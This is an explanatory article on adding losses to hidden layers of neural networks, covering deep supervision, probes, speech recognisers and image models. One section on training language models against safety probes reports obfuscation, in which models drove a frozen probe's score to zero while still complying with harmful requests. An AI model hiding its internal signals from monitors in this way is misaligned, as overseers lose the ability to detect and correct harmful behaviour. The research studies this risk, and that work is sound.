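# Training a neural network's hidden layers directly: what it does to representations, probes and behaviour

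## What does it mean to train a hidden layer directly?

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by passing it through a series of steps called layers. Most training scores only the final output. Training a hidden layer directly means also scoring the numbers a middle layer produces, and adjusting the network to improve that score too. Image researchers took up the idea in 2014, mainly to make deep networks easier to train. More recently, other researchers have applied it to language models, hoping to make them less toxic, less sycophantic or more honest.

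### Layers, losses and gradients

A layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies it by a table of adjustable numbers called weights, and usually applies a simple rule to the result, such as replacing negative values with zero. The new list goes to the next layer. The lists between input and output are the network's hidden representations, or activations. A large language model produces thousands of these numbers at every layer for each piece of text.

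The loss is a number that measures how badly the network does on its training examples. For an image classifier, the loss is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability. The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as each weight changes. If raising a weight by 0.001 raises the loss by 0.002, the gradient for that weight is 2, and training lowers the weight slightly. An algorithm called backpropagation computes these gradients from the last layer back to the first, and training repeats the adjustment many thousands of times.

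*Deeply-supervised Knowledge Synergy* (Sun, Yao and colleagues, 2019) describes the standard scheme as applying the loss only at the last layer. The middle layers then affect the loss only through the output, and many different hidden representations give the same output. For example, a middle layer might produce a list of numbers h, which the next layer first multiplies by a matrix V. If the middle layer instead produces Rh, where R is any invertible matrix, and VR⁻¹ replaces V, then VR⁻¹Rh = Vh, so everything downstream stays the same, including the loss. The loss is therefore no lower for a version of h that a person could understand.

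### Adding a loss in the middle

Almost every method in this field is a variant of one formula:

> total loss = task loss + λ × loss on layer *l*

The task loss is the ordinary loss on the network's output. The second term is an auxiliary loss, which depends on the activations of layer *l*. The number λ (lambda) sets the weight of the auxiliary loss relative to the task loss. At λ = 0, training is ordinary. At λ = 0.3, a change that cuts the auxiliary loss by 1 lowers the total as long as it adds less than 0.3 to the task loss. If λ is very large, training can reduce the auxiliary loss while making the network worse at its task.

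As Li, Wang and colleagues (2022) explain in *A Comprehensive Review on Deep Supervision*, the task loss sends gradients to all the weights, but the extra term sends them only to weights up to and including layer *l*, because weights above it cannot change what layer *l* produces.

Two groups arrived at this technique, now called deep supervision, independently in 2014. At the time nobody was sure how to make networks much deeper, as the inventors of one version recall in *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025). A central obstacle was the vanishing gradient. Backpropagation multiplies the gradient by some factor at each layer on the way down, and if each layer shrinks it to a tenth, a ten-millionth is left after seven layers and the early weights barely move. Lee, Xie and colleagues (2014), in *Deeply-Supervised Nets*, attached a small classifier to every hidden layer and called its loss a "companion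 objective". Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014), in *Going Deeper with Convolutions*, attached two to the middle of GoogLeNet, the 22-layer network that won that year's ImageNet image-classification contest. They gave the extra losses a weight of 0.3 and discarded the extra classifiers after training. Wang, Lee and colleagues (2015), in *Training Deeper Convolutional Networks with Deep Supervision*, used the vanishing gradient to choose the spot: they ran 10 to 50 steps of ordinary training and put the extra classifier after the layer where the average gradient dropped below 10⁻⁷. They also shrank λ towards zero as training went on, so that by the end only the task loss counted. (The gradient story may not be the right explanation of why the technique helps. Within about a year Szegedy, Vanhoucke and colleagues (2015), in *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision*, were arguing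 that the extra classifiers mainly reduce overfitting.)

Lee and colleagues had another motive, which matters more for later work. A classifier does better with good features, so they used a small classifier's performance on a hidden layer as a proxy for that layer's quality. They saw that optimizing the proxy might interfere with the final output, so they designed the companion term to switch off once its loss fell below a set threshold.

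### Probes and AUC

Two years later, Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, used nearly the same device only for measurement. A probe is a small classifier, often linear, that predicts some property from a hidden representation. Suppose the representation is (2.0, −1.0, 0.5) and the probe has weights (1.0, 0.5, −2.0) and a constant of 0.3. The probe multiplies each number by its weight, then adds the results and the constant: 2.0 − 0.5 − 1.0 + 0.3 = 0.8. The sigmoid function then turns 0.8 into a probability of 0.69. Real probes do the same with thousands of numbers.

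Alain and Bengio compared probes to thermometers, and they blocked the probe's gradient from reaching the network so that measuring a layer could not change it. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, the error of their probes fell almost steadily from 94% near the input to 31% near the output. Ordinary training had produced this trend with no loss acting directly on the middle layers. Middle layers can therefore be readable in practice even though nothing guarantees their form. If the gradient were not blocked, the probe's loss would become an auxiliary loss much like the companion objectives of 2014.

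The usual measure of a probe's performance is the AUC (also written AUROC), the chance that the probe gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one. Suppose a toxicity probe scores three toxic replies 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and three harmless replies 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The toxic reply scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs of a toxic and a harmless reply, all except 0.4 against 0.7, so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0.

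AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If all six scores are halved, it stays at 0.89, but an alarm set to go off at 0.5 will never sound. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning with a probe for whether a problem's answer was derivable, reports a similar effect. Positive scores meant derivable, but in ten trained models the original probe gave underivable problems average scores between +2 and +13, on the wrong side of its cutoff. Derivable problems averaged +22 to +27, and the AUC was 0.92 to 0.99. A high AUC after training therefore means that the information is still there, but the probe may be useless until its cutoff is reset.

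Researchers want to train on probes, not just measure with them, because outputs are sometimes a poor guide. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, give the example of honesty, noting that it is very hard to tell from an answer alone whether a model is being truthful, whereas probes can detect dishonesty with high accuracy. Penalizing the probe's score might therefore train honesty where penalizing the text could not. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) adds that capable models may learn to produce outputs that look aligned without acquiring the intended behaviour, and that this could be harder when the objective also covers the internals. These arguments don't establish that the method works. Wehner and Fritz tested it on toxicity, which an ordinary text classifier already detects well, and present the result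 as a proof of concept.

### Four choices that separate the methods

Deep supervision makes a property easier to read from a layer, while an adversarial loss makes it harder. An adversarial loss trains a classifier to find a property in a layer, such as a speaker's identity, then reverses the classifier's gradient before it reaches the network, so that each update makes the property harder to find. Probe penalties for language models don't fit either aim well. The developer wants to make replies less toxic, not to hide toxicity from the probe, but the loss is the same whether the toxicity is gone or is still there and the probe can't detect it.

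Training a hidden layer directly also requires a target. GoogLeNet's extra classifiers predicted the same 1,000 image labels as its final layer. The target can also be an intermediate step towards the answer. In *Deep Supervision with Intermediate Concepts* (2018), each concept in a hierarchy supervises a hidden layer at a corresponding depth. A second model can supply the target too, and Sun and colleagues mention work that uses the hidden features of a large "teacher" network as hints for a smaller one. Finally, the target can come from a probe, whose score on the layer becomes the loss.

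A probe used this way can stay frozen or keep learning. Wehner and Fritz froze theirs before training the model. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* compares frozen probes with probes that are trained for a few more steps after every model update, using the same labelled examples but the current model's activations. The companion classifiers in deep supervision also learn alongside the network, but their objectives are compatible with the network's, whereas under an adversarial loss or a probe penalty the objectives conflict.

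The last choice is how to use the probe's score to update the weights. Under gradient pressure, training differentiates the score to find which way to move each activation to lower it. Under reward pressure, training uses the score only to rate outputs as better or worse. Wehner and Fritz tried both. In their reward-like version, the model wrote five replies to each prompt, and the probe picked the least and most toxic. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard preference-training method, then made replies like the least toxic one more likely and replies like the most toxic one less likely, without passing a gradient through the probe. *Features as Rewards* (2026) also uses probe scores as rewards, in its case to reduce hallucinations.

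Gradient pressure is likely to be the more fragile of the two. *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems*, a blog post, argues that gradient descent can very easily rotate one representation a little, but needs a lot of training to change a large circuit. If both changes lower the probe's score, the small rotation will happen first. This is an intuition that later sections test.

| Method | Aim | Target | Classifier or probe | Signal |
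|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet's extra classifiers | Label readable | Image label | Trained alongside | Gradient |
| Adversarial loss | Attribute unreadable | Attribute label | Trained alongside | Reversed gradient |
| Wehner and Fritz, penalty | Probe reads "not toxic" | Probe | Frozen | Gradient |
| Wehner and Fritz, preference pairs | Probe reads "not toxic" | Probe | Frozen | Reward |
| *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* | Probe reads "harmless" or "honest" | Probe | Both, compared | Gradient |

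### What the training can do to the model

When a toxicity probe's scores fall during training, the developer hopes that the model has stopped computing the toxic reply, or stopped using what it computes, and therefore behaves differently on new prompts. Evidence for this has to include the model's behaviour, because a property can stay readable in a model that no longer acts on it. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, models trained with probes that were updated during training complied much less with harmful requests, yet newly trained probes still separated harmful from harmless text about as well as before.

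The outcome developers fear is obfuscation, where the behaviour stays but the signal that used to reveal it fades. The same study produced a clear case with frozen probes, in which the probe loss went to zero while the models kept complying with harmful requests.

Probes can also fail when nobody trains against them, because training of any kind can shift how a model encodes a property. This shift is called representation drift. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) froze a set of safety probes and then updated the models underneath. Storing the weights at lower precision lowered a probe's AUC by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of tests, while routine fine-tuning with small add-on weight matrices did so in 43%. Fitting new probes on the updated models recovered most of the loss. Refitting recovered less in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026),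 where a frozen probe fell from 0.864 to 0.714 during reinforcement learning on a coding reward and a refitted one fell to 0.792. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), probes fell to near chance within 1,500 steps of further training, through a drift much like the scrambling by R described earlier. Undoing a rotation recovered about half of the loss, and full recovery also required undoing some stretching or skewing. However, a representation can move without disabling a probe, as *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) points out.

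Wehner and Fritz also checked their models with held-out probes, which they had not used in training, and with retrained probes, because drift and obfuscation can affect a frozen probe in the same way.

Goodhart's law is the general form of this danger: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. A probe that detects toxicity well in a model may detect it badly after the model is trained to lower that probe's score. The law applies to other kinds of training too. In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, interpretability researcher Neel Nanda argues that all model training optimises some proxy for the desired behaviour, and that whether internals are a worse proxy than outputs is an empirical question.

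Goodhart's law matters more when a network can easily satisfy the measure without serving the goal. This is hard with GoogLeNet's extra classifiers because they predict the same label as the final layer, so a middle layer that makes the label easier to read has already done part of the classification. It is much easier with a toxicity penalty based on a probe, since the activations can cross to the harmless side of the probe's boundary while the reply stays word for word the same.

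## What changes in a speech recogniser when a middle layer gets its own training target?

Speech researchers usually add a loss to a middle layer to lower a recogniser's word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. A lower error rate could mean that the extra loss reorganised the layer, or just that it made the network easier to train. Several groups have also examined the layers themselves, and their measurements don't always correlate with the error rate.

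### Training without timings

A recogniser's encoder splits a recording into frames, each a few hundredths of a second long, and produces a list of activations for each frame. The output projection, a final table of weights, turns each list into probabilities for every letter or word fragment, plus a "blank" that stands for no letter. The training data includes the transcript but not the frame in which each letter falls. Connectionist temporal classification (CTC) therefore adds up the probabilities of all the frame-by-frame labellings that produce the transcript after merging repeated letters and removing blanks.

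Suppose a recording of the word "at" has three frames, and the probabilities of a, t and blank (–) are (0.7, 0.1, 0.2) in the first, (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) in the second and (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) in the third. Five labellings reduce to "at": aat, att, a–t, –at and at–. The probability of aat is 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.168, and the probabilities of all five sum to 0.629. The CTC loss is the negative logarithm of that sum, about 0.46.

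CTC labels all the frames at once, which makes it fast. But the output step can't use one letter to help predict the next, so the encoder has to represent whatever the model learns about spelling.

### The same transcript, halfway up

Lee and Watanabe (2021), in *Intermediate Loss Regularization for CTC-based Speech Recognition*, proposed intermediate CTC, on which much later work builds. The recording passes through all the layers as usual. Training then takes the activations of the middle layer (the 6th of 12, say), applies the output projection to them as if they had come from the last layer, and computes a second CTC loss against the same transcript:

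> total loss = (1 − w) × final CTC loss + w × middle CTC loss, with w = 0.3

At test time the recogniser ignores the middle prediction, so it runs no slower than before.

Intermediate CTC came out of stochastic depth, which randomly skips layers during training so that the network depends less on any one of them. Stochastic depth almost never skips all the upper layers at once, so the lower layers can still depend on them, whereas intermediate CTC in effect skips the whole upper half.

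Because both losses use the same output projection, the middle layer loses some of the freedom described in the previous section. If it produced Rh instead of h, the later layers could still undo R, but the projection could not, so the middle loss would rise. *Non-Autoregressive ASR with Self-Conditioned Folded Encoders* (2022) makes the similar point that the middle representations come to follow distributions that the same linear layer can tell apart. The middle layer can still keep other information in directions that the projection ignores. A model with 256 numbers per frame and about 50 output characters has some 200 of these.

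Lee and Watanabe's most detailed tests used the Wall Street Journal corpus (WSJ), 81 hours of English speech. On its eval92 test set, the middle loss cut word error from 16.5% to 13.6% in a 12-layer Transformer and from 13.9% to 12.4% in a 24-layer one. The 12-layer model with the extra loss did slightly better than a plain model twice as deep. On AISHELL-1, a Mandarin corpus, the 12-layer model's character error fell only from 6.3% to 6.2%. Nozaki and Komatsu (2021), in *Relaxing the Conditional Independence Assumption of CTC-based ASR*, reran the method with 18 layers and five middle losses, and WSJ error fell from 14.9% to 12.7%.

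The exact position of the loss made little difference. Error was 12.4% with the loss at layer 12 of 24 and 12.9% with it at layer 6, both well below the plain model's 13.9%. Using three middle losses together gave 12.0%.

It mattered more that both losses acted at the same time. In one variant, each training step used only the middle loss with probability 0.3 and only the final loss otherwise. Averaged over many steps this is the same objective, yet the 12-layer model reached 15.0% instead of 13.6%. Lee and Watanabe argue that a step that sees only the middle loss may make the model forget features that the final loss needs and the middle loss doesn't. They did not look for the forgotten features, and switching at random also makes the gradient noisier, which could do harm by itself. If they are right, though, a middle loss can damage a network even when its target is the very transcript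 the network should produce. (Image models trained only on local losses, which the next section covers, also lose information that later layers need.)

### Evidence from inside the network

A follow-up study, *Layer Pruning on Demand with Intermediate CTC* (Lee, Kang and Watanabe, 2021), compared the layers' activations, which can show changes in the middle layer that error rates can't. It used SVCCA, which finds the linear projections of two layers' activations that correlate best and averages the correlations. In a 24-layer model with a middle loss at layer 12, that layer was much more similar to the last layer and its neighbours than in a plain model. The first few layers were slightly less similar to the rest. SVCCA disregards linear transformations, so the greater similarity can't be due merely to the shared projection making both layers use the same coordinates.

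They then trained a 24-layer model with stochastic depth and with middle losses at layers 6 and 12, raising w to 0.66 so that all three CTC losses counted equally. After training, they removed everything above layer 12 and applied the output projection there. Without further training, the half-sized model had nearly the same error as a 12-layer model trained separately with the same two techniques. Training this way did not make the full model less accurate. A 24-layer model trained with neither technique performed badly after the same pruning.

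This is better evidence than a probe's accuracy because the recogniser's own output projection could decode the middle layer, without a new classifier being fitted to it. The pruning study also found that the extra middle loss and the higher w greatly improved the pruned models but barely changed the full model's error. Two recognisers can therefore have about the same accuracy but very different middle layers.

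In these models, the middle transcript isn't passed to later layers. Nozaki and Komatsu changed this with self-conditioned CTC. After every third layer, their model converts the predicted letter probabilities back into activations and adds them to the next layer's input. This lowered WSJ error further, from 12.7% to 11.9%. Their paper shows the model's transcripts at different layers for a clip from a TED talk. The phrase "stabilized slide show" comes out as "stable i sl show" at layer 6, "stbize slide show" at layer 12 and "stabilized slideshow" at layer 18. Adding more middle losses hardly helped plain intermediate CTC but kept improving self-conditioned models, which suggests that their later layers use the earlier predictions.

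IBM still trains recognisers this way. The encoder in *Granite-speech* (2025) has a self-conditioned loss at its middle layer, weighted 0.2, and a loss at its last layer, weighted 0.8. *Design of the IBM Granite 5.0 TurboCTC ASR Model* (Kingsbury, Saon and colleagues, 2026) keeps those weights in a 16-layer model that was the fastest on a public speech-recognition leaderboard in September 2026. Removing self-conditioning raised the model's average error over seven test sets from 5.83% to 6.00%. The gain from self-conditioning is small compared with those of 2021, but this model is far stronger and was trained on about 60,000 hours of audio.

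### Simpler targets for lower layers

Intermediate CTC trains a middle layer on the finished transcript. An older approach trains lower layers on simpler targets, chosen to match what those layers tend to encode anyway. *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model* (2026) summarises probing studies of speech encoders, which have often found local acoustic detail in early layers. Phones (individual speech sounds), intonation and speaker identity are easier to read from middle layers, and late layers tend to encode words.

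Toshniwal, Tang and colleagues (2017), in *Multitask Learning with Low-Level Auxiliary Tasks for Encoder-Decoder Based Speech Recognition*, tried to reinforce this order in a four-layer encoder trained on 300 hours of telephone calls. Layer 3 had to predict the phones, which a pronunciation dictionary supplied from the transcript. Layer 2 had to predict a finer label for each frame, marking which part of a phone it belonged to. These finer labels came from an older type of recogniser. Together the two losses cut word error on the Eval2000 test calls from 33.7% to 32.0%. The phone loss alone cut it to 32.6% when applied at layer 3, but gave no improvement at layer 4, the top of the encoder.

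A year later, Krishna, Toshniwal and Livescu (2018), in *Hierarchical Multitask Learning for CTC-based Speech Recognition*, moved a phone loss through every layer of a five-layer CTC model. On their development data, the results were:

| Layer with the phone loss | Word error | Phone error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.5% | – |
| 1 | 25.5% | 36.2% |
| 2 | 23.0% | 22.8% |
| 3 | 21.5% | 17.0% |
| 4 | 22.4% | 15.0% |
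| 5 | 22.8% | 13.2% |

The layer-3 version also reduced error on Eval2000, from 27.7% to 24.7%. Phones were easiest to predict from the top layer, even though the recogniser performed best with the phone task at a lower layer.

Krishna and colleagues conclude that probing an ordinary model would be an unreliable way to choose where to put a loss. Earlier researchers had probed a different recogniser, trained only on its final output, and found its first layer the most useful for classifying phones. In Krishna and colleagues' model, however, a phone loss on the first layer did not improve word error. They don't consider the two findings contradictory, because the phone loss helped to shape their network, while the earlier one was probed after ordinary training.

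Some of the benefit probably came from making training easier rather than from matching targets to layers. When Krishna and colleagues used only a tenth of the data, the plain model failed to train, but adding the phone loss at any layer let it train, and the top layer worked about as well as any other. The middle layers had an advantage only with at least half of the data.

The best recent evidence for matching comes from a different kind of recogniser, the Aligner-Encoder, which has to move the information for the first word fragment to its first output position, the second to the second, and so on. With ordinary training, the last few layers do this rearrangement. Lee, Mimura and Moriya (2026), in *Progressive Alignment Objectives for Aligner-Encoder based ASR*, added a CTC loss at layer 12 of 17. Word error fell from 5.0% to 3.4% on LibriSpeech's test set of clean audiobook recordings,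 and from 7.8% to 6.0% on its harder test set. Adding an alignment loss at layer 15 lowered the error rates further, to 3.1% and 5.6%. Its target was the same transcript cut into smaller fragments, from a vocabulary of 256 instead of 1,024.

Using smaller fragments instead of full-sized ones as the target at layer 15, with the same CTC target at layer 12, lowered error from 3.7% to 3.2% on the easier test set and from 6.3% to 5.8% on the harder one. Attention maps plot the positions each layer draws information from. For one example recording, they show that layer 14 lined the audio up with the small fragments and layer 16 regrouped them into the larger ones. The reported gain over the plain model is probably somewhat inflated, because that model had 7.8% error on the harder test set, compared with 6.5% for the original Aligner-Encoder. Part of the gain came from the extra losses repairing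 a baseline that had not trained well.

### What a speech model gives up

A recogniser has little use for the speaker's identity, but a general-purpose speech model such as HuBERT may need it. HuBERT learns from audio without transcripts. Training hides stretches of a recording, and the model predicts which of several hundred sound clusters each hidden frame belongs to. These clusters roughly correspond to phones. HuBERT's lower layers are the most useful for speaker tasks and its upper layers for content.

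In *Self-Supervised Learning for Speech Recognition with Intermediate Layer Supervision*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2021) aimed to make more of the network represent content. Their method, ILS-SSL, adds HuBERT's cluster-prediction loss at layer 4 of the 12-layer base model and layer 9 of the 24-layer large model. They then trained both models to transcribe speech, with a CTC loss at the top layer only. On the harder LibriSpeech test set, ILS-SSL reduced the base model's error from 13.2% to 10.1% with 100 hours of transcripts (a 23.5% relative reduction), and the large model's from 4.3% to 3.8% with 960 hours (11.6%). When an external language model corrected the output, the large model's error fell only from 3.3% to 3.2%.

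Some of this improvement came from the new models' extra encoding of the distance between frames rather than from the middle loss. In a smaller comparison with 10 hours of transcripts, the error rate was 16.8% for HuBERT, 13.1% for ILS-SSL, and 14.5% for ILS-SSL without the extra encoding. By that count, the middle loss accounts for about three fifths of the improvement.

Wang, Wu and colleagues also grouped each layer's activations into clusters and scored how closely the clusters matched the phones in the recording. In HuBERT only layers 5 to 12 scored above 0.6, while in ILS-SSL layers 2 to 12 did. The higher score at layer 4 is expected because the loss there uses phone-like clusters as targets, but layers 2 and 3 also rose above 0.6 without a loss of their own.

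The cost on speaker tasks was small. Accuracy at identifying the speaker fell from 81.42% to 79.29%. Error rose from 5.11% to 5.24% at deciding whether two recordings share a speaker, and from 5.88% to 6.31% at working out who spoke when. Emotion recognition, which also depends on more than the words, improved slightly. Each comparison rests on a single pair of models, so the smallest differences may not mean much. Still, all three speaker tasks got worse, as one would expect if content had taken over some of the lower layers' capacity. Most of the speaker information remained readable. (Training an encoder to hide the speaker on purpose is the subject of a later section.)

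Measuring how well a property can be read from a layer can understate such a shift. *Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) introduces an encoding probe, which reverses the usual direction by predicting a layer's activations from known properties of the recording, such as its phones, acoustics and speaker. How much worse the prediction gets when one property is left out shows how much of the activations that property explains. The paper applies this probe to wav2vec2, another speech model, after transcription training with a loss at the last layer only. An ordinary probe could still identify speakers from the top layers at well above chance, but speaker identity explained very little of the activations there. So even a loss on the output can reduce a property to a small share of a layer's activations without erasing it, and accuracy on speaker tasks, the only measure available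 for ILS-SSL, could miss much of that change.

*Progressive Residual Extraction based Pre-training for Speech Representation Learning* (2024) describes a design meant to avoid the trade-off. It uses separate modules to extract pitch and speaker information, then removes this information from the main branch before that branch predicts the clusters.

### Pretrained models and decoders

Middle losses have helped less when the network was already well organised. When Wang, Wu and colleagues added CTC losses at the middle layer, layer 4, while training their models to transcribe, HuBERT's error rose from 16.8% to 17.9% and that of ILS-SSL from 13.1% to 16.7%. Layer 4 may be too low to produce a transcript, and training it to do so with only 10 hours of examples may have damaged features that the upper layers relied on.

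Lee, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mixture-of-Experts with Intermediate CTC Supervision for Accented Speech Recognition*, found no such harm, but little benefit either. They took recognisers trained on 960 hours of audiobooks and adapted them to accented English. On accents in the training data, ordinary intermediate CTC lowered word error from 13.3% to 13.0% in their small model and from 8.9% to 8.8% in the medium one, and left it at 6.9% in the large one. Intermediate CTC helped more when they gave the network several parallel modules, or experts, that specialise in different accents, and attached a CTC loss to each. In the large model, adding these losses to the experts lowered error from 5.9% to 5.5% on accents in the training data and from 14.2% to 12.5% on accents absent from it, though the extra output layers also made the network somewhat bigger.

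Many recognisers also have a decoder, which writes the transcript one word fragment at a time from the encoder's output and the text so far. *DeCRED* (Polok, Kesiraju and colleagues, 2025) adds the extra loss there, with a weight of 0.4. It attaches a second classifier to layer 6 of an 8-layer decoder and trains it to predict the same next fragment as the last layer. On seven test sets from the same sources as the training data, average error went from 6.4% to 6.3%, and the difference was not statistically significant on any single set. On four sets from new sources, average error fell from 18.2% to 16.2%, with clear improvements on three and a slight increase in error on the fourth. In a separate test with small models on TED talks, the error rate was 7.6% with plain training, 7.5% with intermediate CTC in the encoder and 7.0% with the decoder loss. A slower search through many candidate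 transcripts lowered these rates to 7.2%, 7.1% and 6.8%, which narrowed the gap.

As in the pruning experiments, stopping at the supervised layer lost little accuracy. When the decoder chose each fragment greedily, without the encoder's CTC scores, average error was 6.7% whether the model stopped at layer 6 or ran all eight layers. With the CTC scores, running the last two layers reduced error from 6.6% to 6.3%.

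Polok and colleagues think that the loss improves the decoder's ability to predict text without the audio. To test this, they blanked out the audio and measured the decoder's perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely text fragments its predictions are spread over. Perplexity fell on ten of eleven test sets, often by half, for example from 298 to 140 on TED talks. The exception was WSJ, where it rose from 677 to 723 even though word error fell from 1.8% to 1.5%. They caution that the perplexity estimate is approximate and may not be valid for every model, so the WSJ result may reflect a flaw in the measure, or the extra loss may have helped there in some other way.

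## What changes in an image model when a middle layer gets its own training target?

Extra classifiers on hidden layers slightly improved the image networks of 2014 but often harmed later ones. Li and Chen (2020), in *Dynamic Hierarchical Mimicking Towards Consistent Optimization Objectives*, put GoogLeNet's gain at only about 0.5%. The vanishing gradient soon stopped being a serious problem, because each block of layers in a ResNet adds its result to its input instead of replacing it, which gives the gradient a short path back. ResNets with hundreds of layers train without trouble, so an extra classifier in one matters mainly for its effect on the features.

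### Simple classifiers on early layers

Sun and colleagues added classifiers at two middle points of an 18-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet. Simple classifiers lowered the network's final accuracy by 1.17 percentage points. When each classifier had several layers, built from the same blocks as the main network, accuracy rose by 0.60 points. With an added loss that pushed all the classifiers towards the same predictions, the gain was 2.38 points. This last network had the highest training error of the four and the lowest test error, so the extra losses seem to have worked by reducing overfitting, as Szegedy and colleagues had suspected in 2015.

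Li and Chen attribute the harm to the classifier being too simple. Early layers pick up fine detail such as edges and textures, which is little help in telling whether a photograph shows a cat or a dog. A simple classifier can do well there only if the layer itself starts to separate cats from dogs, and the layer may then lose detail that later layers would have used. A classifier with layers of its own can do the separating itself, without changing the early features. Li and Chen also suspect that classifiers at different depths require conflicting changes to the layers they share, so that their gradients partly cancel.

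Huang, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Scale Dense Networks for Resource Efficient Image Classification*, measured how much a classifier attached to an intermediate layer interferes with the final one. They wanted networks with early exits, which can stop partway through when an image is easy. They attached a single extra classifier at one of six evenly spaced positions, gave its loss the same weight as the final classifier's, and trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. In a ResNet, the extra classifier reduced the final classifier's accuracy by up to 7%, with larger reductions when it was attached earlier in the network.

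The extra classifier reduced final accuracy much less in a DenseNet, and its position made little difference. Every layer in a DenseNet receives the outputs of all the layers before it, so if the extra classifier makes one layer's features less useful, later layers can still use the features from earlier ones. This is consistent with the idea that the ResNet's early layers were losing information, but the two designs also differ in other ways, and Huang and colleagues inferred this loss from accuracy alone.

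Early losses worked better in speech encoders, where intermediate CTC still helped at layer 6 of 24. One likely reason is that every Transformer layer can use the whole recording, whereas each unit in an early ResNet layer receives input from only a small patch of the image, which provides little information about what the whole image shows.

### Modules that get no gradient from the output

In all of these networks, the early layers still receive a gradient from the final loss. If an early layer discards something the final classifier needs, the final loss rises and its gradient pushes the layer to keep that information. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Locally Supervised Learning*, studied what happens without that gradient. They cut a 32-layer ResNet into modules, gave each module its own classifier and loss, and blocked all gradients between modules. This saves memory because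 training no longer has to store every layer's activations at once. They tested this on CIFAR-10, which has ten categories.

The network's test error was 7.37% with ordinary end-to-end training, 10.30% with two isolated modules, and 24.59% with sixteen.

Wang, Ni and colleagues froze each network and fitted a linear classifier to every layer, much as Alain and Bengio had done. In the networks built from isolated modules, the classifiers were far more accurate on the first module or two than at the same depth of the ordinary network, but the later modules added very little. Accuracy in the ordinary network kept rising with depth, most of all in the late layers, and ended well ahead.

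To find out why, Wang, Ni and colleagues estimated the mutual information between each layer's activations and both the image and its label. Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. With ten equally common categories, activations that always reveal the category carry log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits of information about it. Activations that only narrow the choice to two equally likely categories carry one bit less. Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly for a real network, so the researchers trained further networks to estimate them. One tried to reconstruct the image from a layer's activations, and the smaller its error, the more the layer must have retained about the image. Another tried to classify the image from the same activations, to estimate the information about the label.

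In the ordinary network, information about the image fell gradually from layer to layer as the network discarded what it didn't need, while information about the label stayed level. In the isolated modules, both kinds of information fell sharply within the first few modules. A module two layers deep cannot use every helpful cue in a photograph, and keeping a cue it cannot use does not lower its own loss. Later modules receive only what the earlier ones pass on, so they cannot recover a cue that has been lost.

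The estimates depend on how well the extra networks trained and may understate what the layers held, but the error rates are consistent with them. Making the isolated-module network deeper reduced the error of a 110-layer ResNet with sixteen modules only from 18.92% to 17.35%, compared with 6.50% for end-to-end training.

Wang, Ni and colleagues' remedy, InfoPro, rewards each module for keeping information about the image as well as for classifying it. In principle the module should discard only "nuisance" information, such as the weather in a photograph of a car. That is too hard to compute, so they derived a bound on it, which leads to a simple loss:

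> module loss = λ₁ × error in reconstructing the image + λ₂ × classification loss

| Modules | Classification loss only | InfoPro |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.30% | 7.76% |
| 4 | 16.07% | 8.58% |
| 8 | 21.19% | 11.13% |
| 16 | 24.59% | 12.75% |

The InfoPro results in the table use a small network instead of the linear classifier. Their second term is a contrastive loss, which pulls together the features of images in the same category. With eight modules, either the reconstruction term or the better classifier alone reduced the error to between 14% and 16%, and the two together reduced it to 11.13%. So the simple classifiers caused part of the damage, as in Sun and colleagues' ResNet. On ImageNet, a 101-layer ResNet trained in two InfoPro modules had slightly lower error than the same network trained end to end (21.85% against 22.03%).

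The linear probe was misleading in these experiments, because on the first module it favoured the network that turned out three times worse. The early modules received no gradient from the final loss, which is like setting λ so high that the task loss no longer counts, so the 24.59% figure does not predict the effect of auxiliary losses in general. When an extra classifier is trained alongside the final loss, the drop of up to 7% reported by Huang and colleagues is a better guide to the damage.

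### Giving an image generator another model's features

Since 2024, most work on middle layers in vision has moved to image generators, where the target is usually not a label. A diffusion model is trained on images mixed with random noise and learns to predict how to get back towards the clean image. To generate a new image, it starts from pure noise and applies that prediction repeatedly. SiT, the model in most of these experiments, is a Transformer that processes a compressed version of the image as 256 patches.

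In *Representation Alignment for Generation*, Yu, Kwak and colleagues (2024) probed a SiT image model that had trained for 7 million steps. No loss had been applied directly to its hidden layers, yet a linear probe could classify images from them fairly well, and best at layer 20 of 28. A linear probe did much better on features from DINOv2, a vision model that learns from images without labels. Yu and colleagues suspected that learning good features was the slow part of training a generator, so they used DINOv2's features as a training target for a hidden layer, a method they called representation alignment, or REPA.

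At each training step, the frozen DINOv2 receives the clean image and produces one list of numbers, yₙ, for each patch. SiT receives the noisy version of the same image, and training takes its activations hₙ for each patch at layer 8. A projection head, which is a small network trained alongside SiT, converts hₙ to the same length as yₙ. The loss then compares the two directions by their cosine:

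> total loss = denoising loss − λ × average over patches of cos(yₙ, head(hₙ)), with λ = 0.5

The cosine between a patch's target and the head's output is 1 when the two vectors point the same way, whatever their lengths. If the target were (3, 4) and the head produced (4, 3), the cosine would be (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. Neither DINOv2 nor the head is needed after training.

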